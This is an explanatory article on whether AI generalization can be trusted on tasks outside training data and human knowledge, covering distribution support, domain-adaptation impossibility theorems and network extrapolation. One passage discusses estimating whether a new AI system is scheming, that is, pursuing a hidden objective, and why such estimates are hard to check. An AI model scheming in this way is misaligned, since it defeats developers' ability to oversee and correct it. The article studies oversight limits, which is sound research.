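# Tasks outside human knowledge and training data: whether AI generalization to them can be trusted

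## What it means for a task to lie outside human knowledge and outside training data

In machine learning, generalization means giving correct outputs for inputs that were not among the training examples. All useful AI systems generalize to some extent, and a person could check most of their work by looking up or working out the right answer. For some tasks, nobody can make this check because no dataset contains the answer and no person knows it. People still give AI systems such tasks, which vary more than one might expect.

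A mathematician conjectures that a pattern holds for all numbers. It holds for every number anyone has tried, but no one has proved it. She asks an AI system for a proof, which is reasonable because such systems settled several well-known conjectures in 2026.

A weather service is watching a storm that may become stronger than any on record. Hurricane Patricia set the record in October 2015, when its sustained winds reached 345 km/h off western Mexico. Mersereau (2026), in *Hurricane Patricia remains the strongest hurricane ever observed*, reports that no hurricane has been stronger since. A stronger one would be a gray swan, the term that Hakim and Agrawal (2026) use in *Gray Swan Factory* for a plausible extreme event that nobody has observed. They made artificial gray swans by slightly changing the starting conditions of real hurricanes in a weather model.

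An AI company deciding whether its next system is safe to release might ask its current system for an estimate. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe that estimate as the probability that the new system is not scheming, that is, not pursuing a hidden objective.

People often describe all of these as going "beyond the data", a phrase that covers several different difficulties. Telling them apart requires some understanding of how a network produces its answers.

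### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a very large formula. It takes in numbers (the pixels of an image, or codes for words), passes them through layers of simple calculations, and produces other numbers that stand for an answer. What it computes depends on its weights, the strengths of the connections between the units in those layers. A training algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the algorithm runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights where the network makes mistakes.

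Suppose a power company wants to predict a city's electricity demand from the day's temperature. It has records of several thousand past days, each pairing the temperature (the input) with the metered demand (the label). Training starts from random weights, so the first predictions are useless. The algorithm computes the gap between each prediction and its label, changes every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the gap, and repeats this many times. The company keeps some records out of training and uses them to test the model at the end. The labels therefore determine how the weights change during training and let the company measure the result afterwards.

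A neural network turns its input into intermediate lists of numbers, called representations, before computing an answer. In an image network, the early layers pick out edges and simple shapes, and the deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Inputs that look different, such as a photograph and a pencil sketch of the same cat, can end up with similar representations. So an input can differ from the training data in its raw form and still have a representation similar to those of training examples.

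Large language models are trained the same way on a far larger scale. In pre-training, the first stage, nobody has to supply labels, because the label is the next piece of text. Post-training then refines the model, which requires someone or something to judge whether an output is good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which outputs they prefer and the algorithm rewards similar ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic test judges the outputs, which works for mathematics and code.

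A supervisor is the person or weaker model whose labels or judgments train a stronger model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe a human supervisor who must rate a million lines of extremely complicated code generated by a model, but cannot tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

### The support of a distribution

In the power company example, the training distribution can be drawn as a curve above a horizontal temperature axis, with the curve's height showing how common days of each temperature are. In this city the curve rises from the axis at 0 degrees, peaks around 15 and returns to the axis at 30. The support is the range where the curve is above the axis, from 0 to 30 degrees. A day of 29.7 degrees may be missing from the records, but it is within the support, and enough further years of data would include one.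 More data from the same distribution would never include a day of 45 degrees, which is outside the support.

Any difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use is a distribution shift. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, separate shifts that stay within the support from shifts that leave it. If the city's summers warm, so that days near 30 degrees become common, the inputs have shifted but remain inside. Mathematics still gives some protection there: if no kind of day is more than κ times as common in use as it was in training, the average error in use is at most κ times the average error under the training distribution. Outside the support the protection is gone. There is then some set of inputs $X'$ with $P_{\text{test}}(X') > 0$ and $P_{\text{train}}(X') = 0$, and no finite κ connects the two. (Definitions vary a little. *Out-of-Support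 Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) has a stricter one, under which training and test inputs may not overlap at all.)

Predicting demand at 45 degrees is much riskier than at 29.7 because two curves can fit every record from 0 to 30 degrees and still differ above 30. One might keep climbing because people run their air conditioners harder, while the other levels off because every air conditioner in the city is already at full power. The records don't favour either curve. A trained network will still output a number for 45 degrees, and that number depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. The number may be right, but the records give us no reason to think so. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) describes the problem as ill-posed without assumptions about how the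 training region relates to the target. A very large support doesn't solve this by itself. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that learning can fail even when infinitely many different inputs could turn up in training, if none of them reveals the distinction on which the test depends.

Whether a point is outside the training data depends on which boundary one means. If the records cover only winter days below 10 degrees and summer days above 20, then 15 degrees is outside the support, even though it lies between training points. It is still inside their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. Some researchers say extrapolation begins at the edge of the hull, but *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* uses the support.

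With more than one input there is also the case that Netanyahu and colleagues call out-of-combination. The records contain hot days and they contain public holidays, but never a hot public holiday. Each part is within the support and the pair is not. I suspect

 that much of what people call novelty is of this sort, old parts in a new arrangement, and Netanyahu and colleagues prove that under certain structural conditions a model can get such cases right.

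Developers of commercial language models often keep their training data private. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, point out that without those data nobody can measure how far a new problem is from what the model was trained on. To make that distance measurable, they listed the arithmetic programs that a simple grammar allows with up to six operations, and trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) to write a program from 1,000 of its input-output pairs. They measured the distance between programs in two ways, by how the code is structured and by what it computes. When the test programs were structured differently from those in training, performance fell by more than 30%. More varied training data helped with milder shifts, raising the share of correct first attempts from about 10% to about 19%.

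The two distances can give different results. For example, the programs x + x and 2 × x are different code but compute the same thing. Outside the toy world, too, describing a task as "unlike the training data" leaves open in what respect it differs.

### New to humans, unlike the data, impossible to check

Three definitions distinguish the opening tasks. An answer is new to humans if no person has ever had it. An input is unlike the training data, in the strict sense, if it lies outside the support of the training distribution. A task is uncheckable if no person, dataset or checker can establish whether an answer is right when somebody needs it. A checker is anything that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones without already having the answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) mentions formal specifications, test suites for code and observable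 outcomes, alongside stored reference answers, which somebody must have had first.

The conjecture is new to humans but may have neither of the other properties. Its statement can look much like thousands of solved problems in textbooks. A proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, can establish that the proof is correct even if nobody had found it before.

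An input can be unlike the training data even when the task is well within human knowledge. Netanyahu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach goals in one region of space and tested it on goals in another. An engineer could work out the right movement, and anyone can see whether the arm reaches the goal, yet a conventional network can do arbitrarily badly on this task.

Uncheckable questions can be ordinary. One example is whether a driver who died in a collision saw the light turn red. The driver knew, so the answer is not new to humans, and accident files are full of similar questions. But if there was no witness and no recording, no one can check the answer now.

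Two of the properties can also occur without the third. Doctors meet thousands of similar patients, but nobody has ever known whether a particular patient would have recovered without the drug she took, and nothing will reveal it. A clinical trial can't settle this because it gives only an average over many patients. An inscription in an unknown script is unlike anything in the training data and may be too short to confirm any reading, though whoever carved it knew what it meant.

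The record storm is new to humans and, at least in its wind speed, outside the weather records. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) addresses the worry that AI weather models succeed only in conditions that their training data represent well. Officials must decide whether to evacuate a coast before instruments have measured the storm's winds, so they cannot check the forecast. A week later the measurements exist, and whoever trains the next model can check the forecast against them.

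Some tasks can be only partly checked. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that span several specialities, so that no single expert can pick out the right answer. A cardiologist, for example, may still be able to say that a patient's disease is not cardiovascular. Such exclusions are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. If each question has four options, and an expert rules out one wrong option, with each wrong option equally likely to be chosen, then experts will rule out about a third of the model's wrong answers and none of its right ones. So if they rule out the model's answer on 10% of questions, the model is wrong on about 30%.

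Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus. On others their judgment is systematically flawed, so training on their judgments will reward the errors they tend to miss.

The safety estimate has all three properties. Nobody has established whether this system is scheming. The system is more capable than its predecessors, so the evidence comes from systems unlike it. Checking directly would mean putting the system where it could do serious harm and watching what it does.

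### The supervisor's problem

A supervisor can work around any one of these properties on its own. If the answer is new but a checker exists, the supervisor doesn't need to know the answer, because training can reward whatever the checker accepts. If the input is unlike the data but people have the answers, they can label some inputs of the new sort and add them to the training set, which extends its support. If the question is ordinary but nobody can check this particular answer, the supervisor can measure how often the model is right on similar questions with known answers and use that rate as an estimate. This last method is less reliable than it sounds because it assumes that the checkable cases are a fair sample of all cases, and drivers who survive to report what they saw, for example, may differ from those who don't.

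When all three properties coincide, none of these remedies is available. There are no labels to train on and none to test with.

The supervisor can still train the model on a similar task and hope that it generalizes, and this can work surprisingly well. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) trained a classifier of film reviews with a deliberately crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurred more often, and otherwise gave no label. Over five runs, the trained classifier was wrong on at most 16% of the negative reviews and 29% of the positive reviews that the rule could not label, compared with 50% for guessing. They use the term "coverage expansion" for this accuracy on inputs that the supervisor could not label.

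The labels alone do not explain the result. Lang and colleagues note that a classifier that only counts words could fit the same labels perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", but would then be useless on every other review. The successful classifier used the representation of a network already trained on a great deal of text, in which reviews with similar meanings lie close together. The supervisor did not cover the unlabelled reviews, but they were hardly a new kind of text for the network.

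Burns and colleagues studied the wider effect, weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, it typically closed about half the performance gap between the two on language tasks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's error and traces the main limits of weak-to-strong generalization to the training objective and the weak model's quality.

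All of these results were measured against correct answers. Lang and colleagues needed the correct labels of the reviews that their rule had skipped to find the 16% and the 29%. Burns and colleagues also compared their model with true answers, and they note in a footnote that no such answers will exist for tasks humans cannot evaluate. The experiments show that a model can outdo its supervisor, but they do not give a supervisor without answers any way to tell whether this has happened. Bowkis and colleagues likewise point out that safety researchers cannot directly measure generalization to a task on which they cannot evaluate performance.

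In most fields, later experiments or plain failure eventually expose a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety estimates can't safely be corrected this way. If an estimate is too optimistic, the company may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

They see two possible sources of help. One is understanding generalization well enough to use a model's results on questions people can check to predict its results on questions they can't. The other is a way to break an uncheckable task into parts that people can judge. Neither is developed enough yet to settle the third of the opening tasks. A model may already be answering questions of that kind correctly, but it is unclear what could justify believing its answers.

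## From 2010: what can be proved about inputs with no training data

Training data determine a function only at the inputs in the data, so the power company's records did not determine its demand curve above 30 degrees. Since 2010, theorists have worked out how general this problem is and what assumptions are needed to overcome it.

### Two functions that agree on the data

A familiar example comes from calculus. The sine function has a polynomial approximation, its Taylor polynomial of degree 9:

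$$T_9(x) = x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}$$

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial differ by less than 0.01 and would look like one line on a printed graph. Outside that range they diverge quickly. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, while the polynomial is about 11.9 at 2π and close to 800 at 3π.

Suppose someone measures one of these functions between −π and π with an instrument that adds a little random noise. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a limit on every method of telling which function it was. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the functions over the training inputs, σ the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of measurements. Then for at least one of the two functions, the method gives the right answer with probability no higher than

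$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 1/2 at zero. For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With noise of 0.1 and 1,000 evenly spread measurements the limit is 59%, hardly better than tossing a coin. It applies to training error, to error on held-out data and to cross-validation, because all of them use only data from the same window.

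With 100,000 measurements, the limit for this pair rises to 99%, and without noise anyone can tell the two functions apart. But there are infinitely many other candidates, including one that equals the sine exactly up to π and then bends smoothly away from it. For that function and the sine, ε is zero, so the limit stays at 1/2 however many measurements there are. Statisticians call a function identifiable if enough data would single it out, and no function is identifiable outside the support from the data alone.

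Aguilar and colleagues also trained a small network on noiseless sine values from the window. Its error was 0.3% inside the window and 156% between π and 3π. An identical network given sin x and cos x as inputs, instead of x, had an error of 0.3% in both regions. These inputs build in the assumption that the function repeats. The training error was no evidence for that assumption. If the polynomial had been the true function, the same predictions would have been 99.8% off.

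An assumption can also come from earlier training. When the researchers gave values of the polynomial to TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on other time series, it continued them as a sine wave.

### The impossibility theorems

A spam filter trained on one person's mail may have to work on another's. Theorists call this problem domain adaptation. In the standard setting, the learner gets labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples of the inputs people will use the model on.

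In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Luu and colleagues examined three assumptions that might make this possible. The first is covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the rule connecting inputs to labels does not. The second is that the inputs in training and in use are similar, in the sense that any two of the classifiers under consideration disagree about equally often on both. The third is that one of these classifiers does well on both.

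Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a good joint classifier are enough together. If $d$ measures how dissimilar the inputs are, and λ is the sum of the best joint classifier's two error rates, then

$$\text{error in use} \le \text{error in training} + d + \lambda$$

Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either of the other assumptions. They construct cases in which covariate shift holds and $d$ is arbitrarily small, and other cases in which it holds and λ is arbitrarily small. In each case, for every learning algorithm and every sample size, there is a labelling rule under which the algorithm has at least an even chance of being wrong on at least half of the inputs in use.

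The proof for small $d$ needs only a row of evenly spaced points. The odd-numbered points are the training inputs, all labelled 0, and the even-numbered points are the inputs in use. The classifiers are cut-offs, which output 1 to the left of some position and 0 to the right. Two cut-offs disagree only on the stretch between them, and any stretch contains nearly the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so $d$ is small.

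Two labelling rules can both give 0 on the odd points while one gives 1 on all the even points and the other gives 0 on all of them. The learner receives the same data under either rule, so it produces the same classifier. On each even point, that classifier is right under exactly one of the rules. Whatever the learning algorithm, the classifier's error rates on the even points under the two rules therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

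When λ is small, the inputs in use all come from a narrow slice that holds only a small share of the training data. A classifier can fit nearly all the training data and still give either answer in the slice. So a good joint classifier exists whichever rule is true, but the learner cannot identify it.

These constructions may seem to depend on supports that never meet. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the trouble goes deeper. They let the supports overlap generously and still find that the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the exact statement. Suppose every input is at least half as likely in training as in use, and the learner knows a very simple class that contains a perfect classifier for the inputs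 in use. To reach an error of at most ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, it can still need at least

$$\sqrt{(1 - 2(\varepsilon + \delta))\,|X|}$$

examples, labelled and unlabelled together, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, and with ε and δ both at 10%, that is more than $10^{117}$ examples.

In the proof, half of all possible inputs are labelled 0 and the other half 1, at random. Training inputs come from both halves, but the inputs met in use all come from one. A single constant answer is therefore right for every input in use, and the learner only has to find out whether it is 0 or 1. The learner has a labelled sample from training and an unlabelled sample from use, and it can find the answer only if some input appears in both. As with shared birthdays in a school class, such a match becomes likely only when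 the sample sizes approach the square root of the number of possibilities. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, trace the proof to an earlier puzzle of this kind, the Left-Right problem.

The result is consistent with the bound that holds inside the support, where the error in use is at most κ times the error in training. Here κ is only 2, but the bound is useful only if the learner can make its training error small, and it cannot do so with randomly scattered labels.

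Learning is easier if the labels are assumed to be more orderly. Ben-David reports that if the boundaries between labels run mostly through regions with few inputs, a learner can copy the label of the nearest training example, with a guarantee that no longer depends on the number of possible inputs. But the number of training examples needed rises steeply with the number of input variables. With ten variables, halving the part of the error that comes from limited data takes 2,048 times as many examples.

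### Reweighting and representations

The usual remedy for a distribution shift is to reweight the training data. If 29-degree days will be ten times as common in future as in the records, the company counts each such record ten times. Each record gets the weight $p_{\text{use}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, and the weighted average error estimates the error in use.

For a day of 45 degrees, the denominator is zero and, more importantly, the company has no record to weight. Suppose a fifth of future days are above 30 degrees and a classifier predicts whether demand will exceed capacity. The weighted average covers only the other four fifths, so a classifier that looks perfect by this measure could still be wrong on up to 20% of future days.

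Reweighting can also do harm. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks that look the same to the learner, where reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost zero in one and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other. Urner (2013) concludes in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* that reweighting in general needs unrealistically large samples, even when the supports overlap.

A more promising idea is to look for a representation in which training inputs and new inputs overlap, even though the raw inputs do not. This can also fail. Suppose the company's records contain only hot working days, all with high demand, and cool public holidays, all with low demand. Every record fits both the rule that heat raises demand and the rule that work raises demand. The new inputs are hot holidays and cool working days, and the two rules make opposite predictions for all of them.

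If half the days are hot and half are working days in both training and use, a representation that keeps only the temperature makes the two sets look identical, and so does one that keeps only the type of day. An algorithm that searches for a match between training and use would rate both representations as perfect, although one of them may give the wrong answer every time. Johansson and colleagues construct an example of this problem from the four quarters of a square and conclude that no method can solve it without overlap between the two sets or some further assumption.

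In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) score a representation by how badly a predictor using it can do in a new domain while still fitting the training domain as well as possible. (A domain is a setting with its own distribution of inputs, such as photographs or sketches.) Under covariate shift, and if training includes every label, a representation is optimal exactly when it keeps the information needed to predict the label and has the same support in every domain. The second condition means, for example, that a sketch of a cat must map to a representation that photographs of cats also produce.

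Nobody can ensure this without some knowledge of the sketches. Ruan and colleagues compare any representation chosen using only the training domain with a constant one, which turns every input into the same numbers, so the predictor must give the same guess for all of them. For every domain outside the training support on which the chosen representation beats the constant, there are many on which it does worse. For example, if it places unseen sketches of dogs among photographs of cats, the predictor will get all of them wrong. A constant guess between two equally common labels would be right half the time.

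Captions are one way to supply the missing knowledge. People describe a photograph and a sketch of a dog in similar words, so a network that learns to match pictures with captions tends to represent the two similarly. Ruan and colleagues suggest this is one reason CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs, performs well on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

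According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), a guarantee requires either overlap between the training inputs and the new ones or a known form for the function that assigns the labels. If the function is known to be a straight line, for instance, two points determine it everywhere.

Aguilar and colleagues tried this on planets outside the solar system. They fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit their stars at less than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, then predicted the orbital periods of 481 planets further out. Under Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of the distance and the star's mass. A linear fit to the logarithms was off by 3.8% on the outer planets, while a network that used the raw numbers was off by 79%. Giving the network the logarithms reduced its error only to 61%, because the function it learned was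 not linear. The guarantee thus depends on both knowing the law and using a model that obeys it.

The guarantee is weaker if the company knows only that demand never changes by more than 50 megawatts per degree. At 45 degrees, 15 degrees past the last record, two curves that agree on all the records can then differ by at most 2 × 50 × 15 = 1,500 megawatts. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, derive this kind of limit in general and show that knowing only that a curve keeps rising gives no limit, since it may rise however steeply.

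Symmetry can match an unfamiliar input to a familiar one. If a function repeats every 2π, its value at 5 equals its value at 5 − 2π, which lies inside the window from −π to π. Netanyahu and colleagues mention networks with rotational symmetry built in, which predict accurately for objects in orientations absent from the training data. This works only if the symmetry is real, as it is for pictures of chairs but not for digits, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

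A network with a slightly wrong symmetry built in can make large errors outside its training window, and the mistake may not be visible from the training data. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on a periodic function of several variables. Outside the training window, the error was 0.008 with the exact period built in, 0.258 with the frequency set 10% too low, and 0.554 with no period built in. Inside the window, the network with the wrong frequency had a slightly lower error than the one with the exact period. In another test, building in the exact period for only some of the variables gave worse results than not building it in at all.

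### Predicting from a difference

Netanyahu and colleagues found a way to extrapolate without knowing the symmetry in advance. Their approach, which they call transductive, predicts from a known example and the difference between it and the new input. To estimate demand at 45 degrees, the model starts from a recorded day of 25 degrees and predicts the effect of a 20-degree rise. The records include days of 25 degrees and pairs of days 20 degrees apart, such as 5 and 25, but no 20-degree rise from 25. This makes the 45-degree day an out-of-combination case, like the hot public holiday.

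A new combination is not necessarily easier to predict. Suppose a table shows demand, with a row for each starting temperature and a column for each rise. One corner is empty because the records include no large rises from high starting temperatures. To fill it, Netanyahu and colleagues assume that each cell is the product of a number that depends only on the row and a number that depends only on the column, or a sum of a few such products. With a single product, any three cells in a two-by-two block determine the fourth. If one row contains 2 and 6 and the next row begins with 3, the missing cell is 9.

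They also require the filled part of the table to be varied enough to determine these numbers. Under their conditions, and once the training error is low enough, the error on new combinations is at most the training error multiplied by

$$\kappa^2\left(1 + 64\,\frac{M^4}{s^4}\right)$$

Here κ describes how well the filled cells cover the table, M is the largest possible size of a prediction, and s measures how varied the filled cells are. Even with κ = 2 and M = s, the factor is 260, so the guarantee is weak unless the training error is tiny.

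The method also works only a limited distance beyond the training data. Records from 0 to 30 degrees contain no difference greater than 30, so they can't support any prediction above 60 degrees. In the experiments, predictions stayed accurate beyond the training range for a distance about equal to its width. They were good for periodic functions but much less so for polynomials. When a simulated robot had to push an object to goals in a new region, the method's average error was 0.02, compared with 0.26 for a conventional network. On the simpler task of reaching a goal, a plain linear model did just as well as the method.

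All of this requires inputs that one can meaningfully subtract, such as temperatures or positions. It is much less clear what the difference between two research questions would be.

### Learning from noise

Engression, Shen and Meinshausen's method, uses noise to get information about unseen inputs. Suppose demand depends on the true temperature in the city, but the records contain readings from an airport, and the city can be up to 3 degrees warmer or cooler than the reading. On some days recorded as 30 degrees, the city was really at 33, so the demand on those days already carries information about 33 degrees.

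In symbols, $Y = g(X + \eta)$, where X is the reading, η the noise and g the demand curve. The noise changes the input to the curve. If the error instead arises later, in the electricity meter, then $Y = g(X) + \eta$, and a record at 30 degrees gives information only about demand at 30 degrees.

To use the extra information, a model must fit the whole spread of demand at each reading, because the average does not contain it. Shen and Meinshausen prove that with unlimited data the fitted curve equals the true one as far as the noise reaches past the last reading, here up to 33 degrees. A noisier thermometer would extend this range. Their proof assumes that the noise is symmetric and independent of the reading, and that the curve is smooth, nonlinear, and either always rising or always falling near the edge.

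It also assumes that the noise is added to the input before the curve is applied. They work out what happens when this assumption fails for a quadratic curve that the model has seen at only two inputs. With enough data, engression comes close to the straight line through the two points. If the true curve is $x + x^2$ and the inputs are 1 and 2, that line gives 38 at x = 10, where the true value is 110. Ordinary regression might make a larger error, but engression's answer is no longer guaranteed to be right.

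### What the theorems leave open

In the same paper as their impossibility theorems, Ben-David and colleagues remark that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as for machines. This is consistent with the theorems, which prove that every algorithm fails under some labelling rule, not that it fails under every rule. In the example of the odd and even points, an algorithm's error rates under the two rules add up to 1, so an algorithm that gets everything wrong under one rule gets everything right under the other. The theorems rule out a guarantee without assumptions, but an algorithm may still extrapolate well in the actual world, where only one particular rule holds.

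Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case results give too much weight to hard but rare cases. They study the average case instead, assuming that each task is drawn at random from a range of possible tasks and that the learner is given the probability of each. The best learner then gives every input its most probable label given the data. Suppose that in 99% of tasks the even points have the same label as their odd neighbours. A learner that copies the neighbours' label will be wrong on only 1% of the even points on average, though in the worst case it will still get all of them wrong.

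The only remaining difficulty is how to justify the figure of 99%. The justification cannot come from training data at the odd points, so it has to come from elsewhere, such as a physical law or a record of similar extrapolations that somebody later checked.

Researchers can sometimes test an assumption a short way beyond the training data. Aguilar and colleagues held out data from just beyond the training window and used them to choose between a periodic model and several alternatives for the sine. They chose correctly in all 300 trials, compared with 81% for cross-validation inside the window. The power company could do the same by training on days below 25 degrees and testing on days from 25 to 30. A good result would be some evidence that the model is accurate at 33 degrees but much weaker evidence that it is accurate at 45, because the temperature at which every air conditioner reaches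 full power could be just above the highest temperature in the data.

With a large neural network, it is harder even to know which assumption to test, because its designers rarely choose one explicitly. The network's architecture and training determine how it behaves outside the support, and researchers have had to discover that behaviour by experiment.

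## From 2020: what trained networks output far from their training data

The impossibility theorems leave open what a network will output for an input unlike its training data. Work since 2020 describes two common patterns. Some networks continue their last trend in a straight line, while the outputs of others drift towards one fixed value for almost any unfamiliar input.

Suppose a network learns x² from examples spread evenly between −3 and 3, and then has to predict the value at x = 10, which is 100. A network that continues in a straight line from x = 3, where the slope is 6, predicts 6 × 10 − 9 = 51. A network that falls back on the constant that best fits the training examples predicts 3, the average of x² over the training range.

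### Straight pieces that run on forever

Most of the theory concerns networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results, and adds a constant called its bias. It outputs the total if positive and zero otherwise. With one input, the unit's graph is flat on one side of some point and a sloping line on the other. Adding up the outputs of a layer of twelve such units gives a chain of straight pieces with at most twelve bends. With more inputs, the bends become boundaries that divide the input space into regions, and the network computes one linear function in each region.

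Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks of this size on x², using between 5 and 150 points from −3 to 3. With more points, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052 while the number of bends rose only from 10 to 12, so the extra data mostly improved the placement of the bends. Beyond x = 3 there is no data to fit with another bend, so the last straight piece continues. The line 6x − 9, which is tangent to x² at x = 3, misses x² by (x − 3)², which is 0.25 at x = 3.5 and 49 at x = 10.

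A network with finitely many pieces must become linear eventually, but this could happen very far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a limit on how far. Take any direction **v** from the origin and move outwards along it. The network's slope approaches a constant $\beta_{\mathbf v}$, so that for any h > 0

$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)\mathbf v) - f(t\mathbf v)}{h} - \beta_{\mathbf v}\right| < \varepsilon$$

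once the distance t is larger than some constant divided by ε. The proof is for an idealised network with two layers, infinitely many units and infinitesimal training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line fitted the outputs outside the training range almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). The networks accordingly failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, extended the theorem to deeper networks.

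In the idealised setting it is fairly easy to see where the straight line comes from. The prediction, averaged over random starting weights, is a weighted sum over the training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,K(x, x_i)$$

K is a similarity score that depends only on the architecture, and training determines only the weights $a_i$. For a ReLU network with biases, K grows roughly in proportion to x once x is large, and so does the prediction, which is a weighted sum of K terms. Wu and colleagues study networks that also multiply intermediate results together, which makes K grow like a power of x and the prediction continue as a polynomial. They prove that a network with one multiplication, trained on x² only at x = 1 and x = −1, recovers the function everywhere, so it would predict 100 at x = 10.

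Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study networks with a layer norm, a step that rescales the numbers in a layer to a fixed average and spread. This keeps K below a fixed limit, so the prediction stays bounded however far the input is from the training data. They trained small networks on a sine, a straight line and a quadratic. The networks without a layer norm continued the local trend, while those with one levelled off soon after the data ended. Levelling off is safer if the output is, say, the voltage for a robot arm, but it gives wrong predictions for the straight line, the one case that a plain ReLU network gets right.

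The type of unit matters too. Rocha and colleagues also fitted x² with sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, and the network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A GELU unit, common in transformers, is flat at one end and keeps rising at the other. A GELU network usually contains units facing both ways, so it rises on both sides. At x = 200, the GELU network they trained predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

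### When a straight line is the right answer

A network needs suitable training data to learn even a linear function. If the target is y = x and every training input is positive, the function |x| fits the examples equally well. A ReLU network can represent both functions, so it needs examples on both sides of zero. Xu and colleagues generalise this to any number of inputs. If the support of the training data contains a connected region with a point in every direction from the origin, the idealised network converges to the linear target everywhere as the data grow. When they held one input constant or allowed only negative values in training, the errors outside the data were much larger.

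They link this condition to spurious correlations. If a collection of photographs shows camels only in deserts, it lacks the direction that would separate the animal from the background. The power company's data has the same kind of gap because it includes no hot public holidays.

Most problems of interest are not linear. Xu and colleagues suggest building the nonlinear steps into the architecture, so that the network has to learn only the linear ones. Their main example is finding the shortest route through a network of roads. A standard algorithm, Bellman–Ford, finds the distance to each place u in rounds:

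$$d_k(u) = \min_v\,\bigl[\,d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\,\bigr]$$

In words, it takes the distance already found to each neighbouring place v, adds the length w of the road from v, and keeps the smallest total. Only the last step, taking the minimum, is nonlinear.

A graph neural network has the same structure. A small network processes each link, and a fixed operation combines the results from all neighbours. If that operation is a minimum, the small network has to learn only addition, which it can extrapolate. If it is a sum, as in most such networks, the small network must also approximate the minimum, and the approximation fails outside the training data. The choice made little difference within the training distribution, but the networks with a built-in minimum were clearly better on graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths. Xu and colleagues prove a result of this kind only for a simpler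 task, finding the largest number of links at any point of a graph. The result requires varied training graphs and fails, for example, if all of them are rings, where every point has two links.

Choosing the inputs well can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict how bodies move under gravity and gave it the gravitational pull between each pair as an extra input. The pull was computed from masses and positions already among the inputs, so it added no information, but it improved predictions for unseen masses and distances. Choosing this input required knowing Newton's law. Aguilar and colleagues found with the outer planets that a linear target is not always enough in practice.

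### Drifting towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the second pattern in networks with many inputs, such as the pixels of an image. They define the optimal constant solution as the single output c that minimises the average training loss L:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(c, y_i)$$

The best guess one can make without looking at the input is the average label for squared error and, for a classifier, the share of each class in the training data.

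Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data to varying degrees. These included noisy and blurred pictures, sketches of objects the network had learned from photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, and Amazon reviews by new users. For each test set, they used a separate small classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. The classifier scored 0.5 if it could not tell them apart and 1 if it always could. They then measured how far the main network's outputs were from the optimal constant. The outputs tended to be closer to the constant when the classifier's score was higher. This held for three loss functions and for convolutional networks and transformers.

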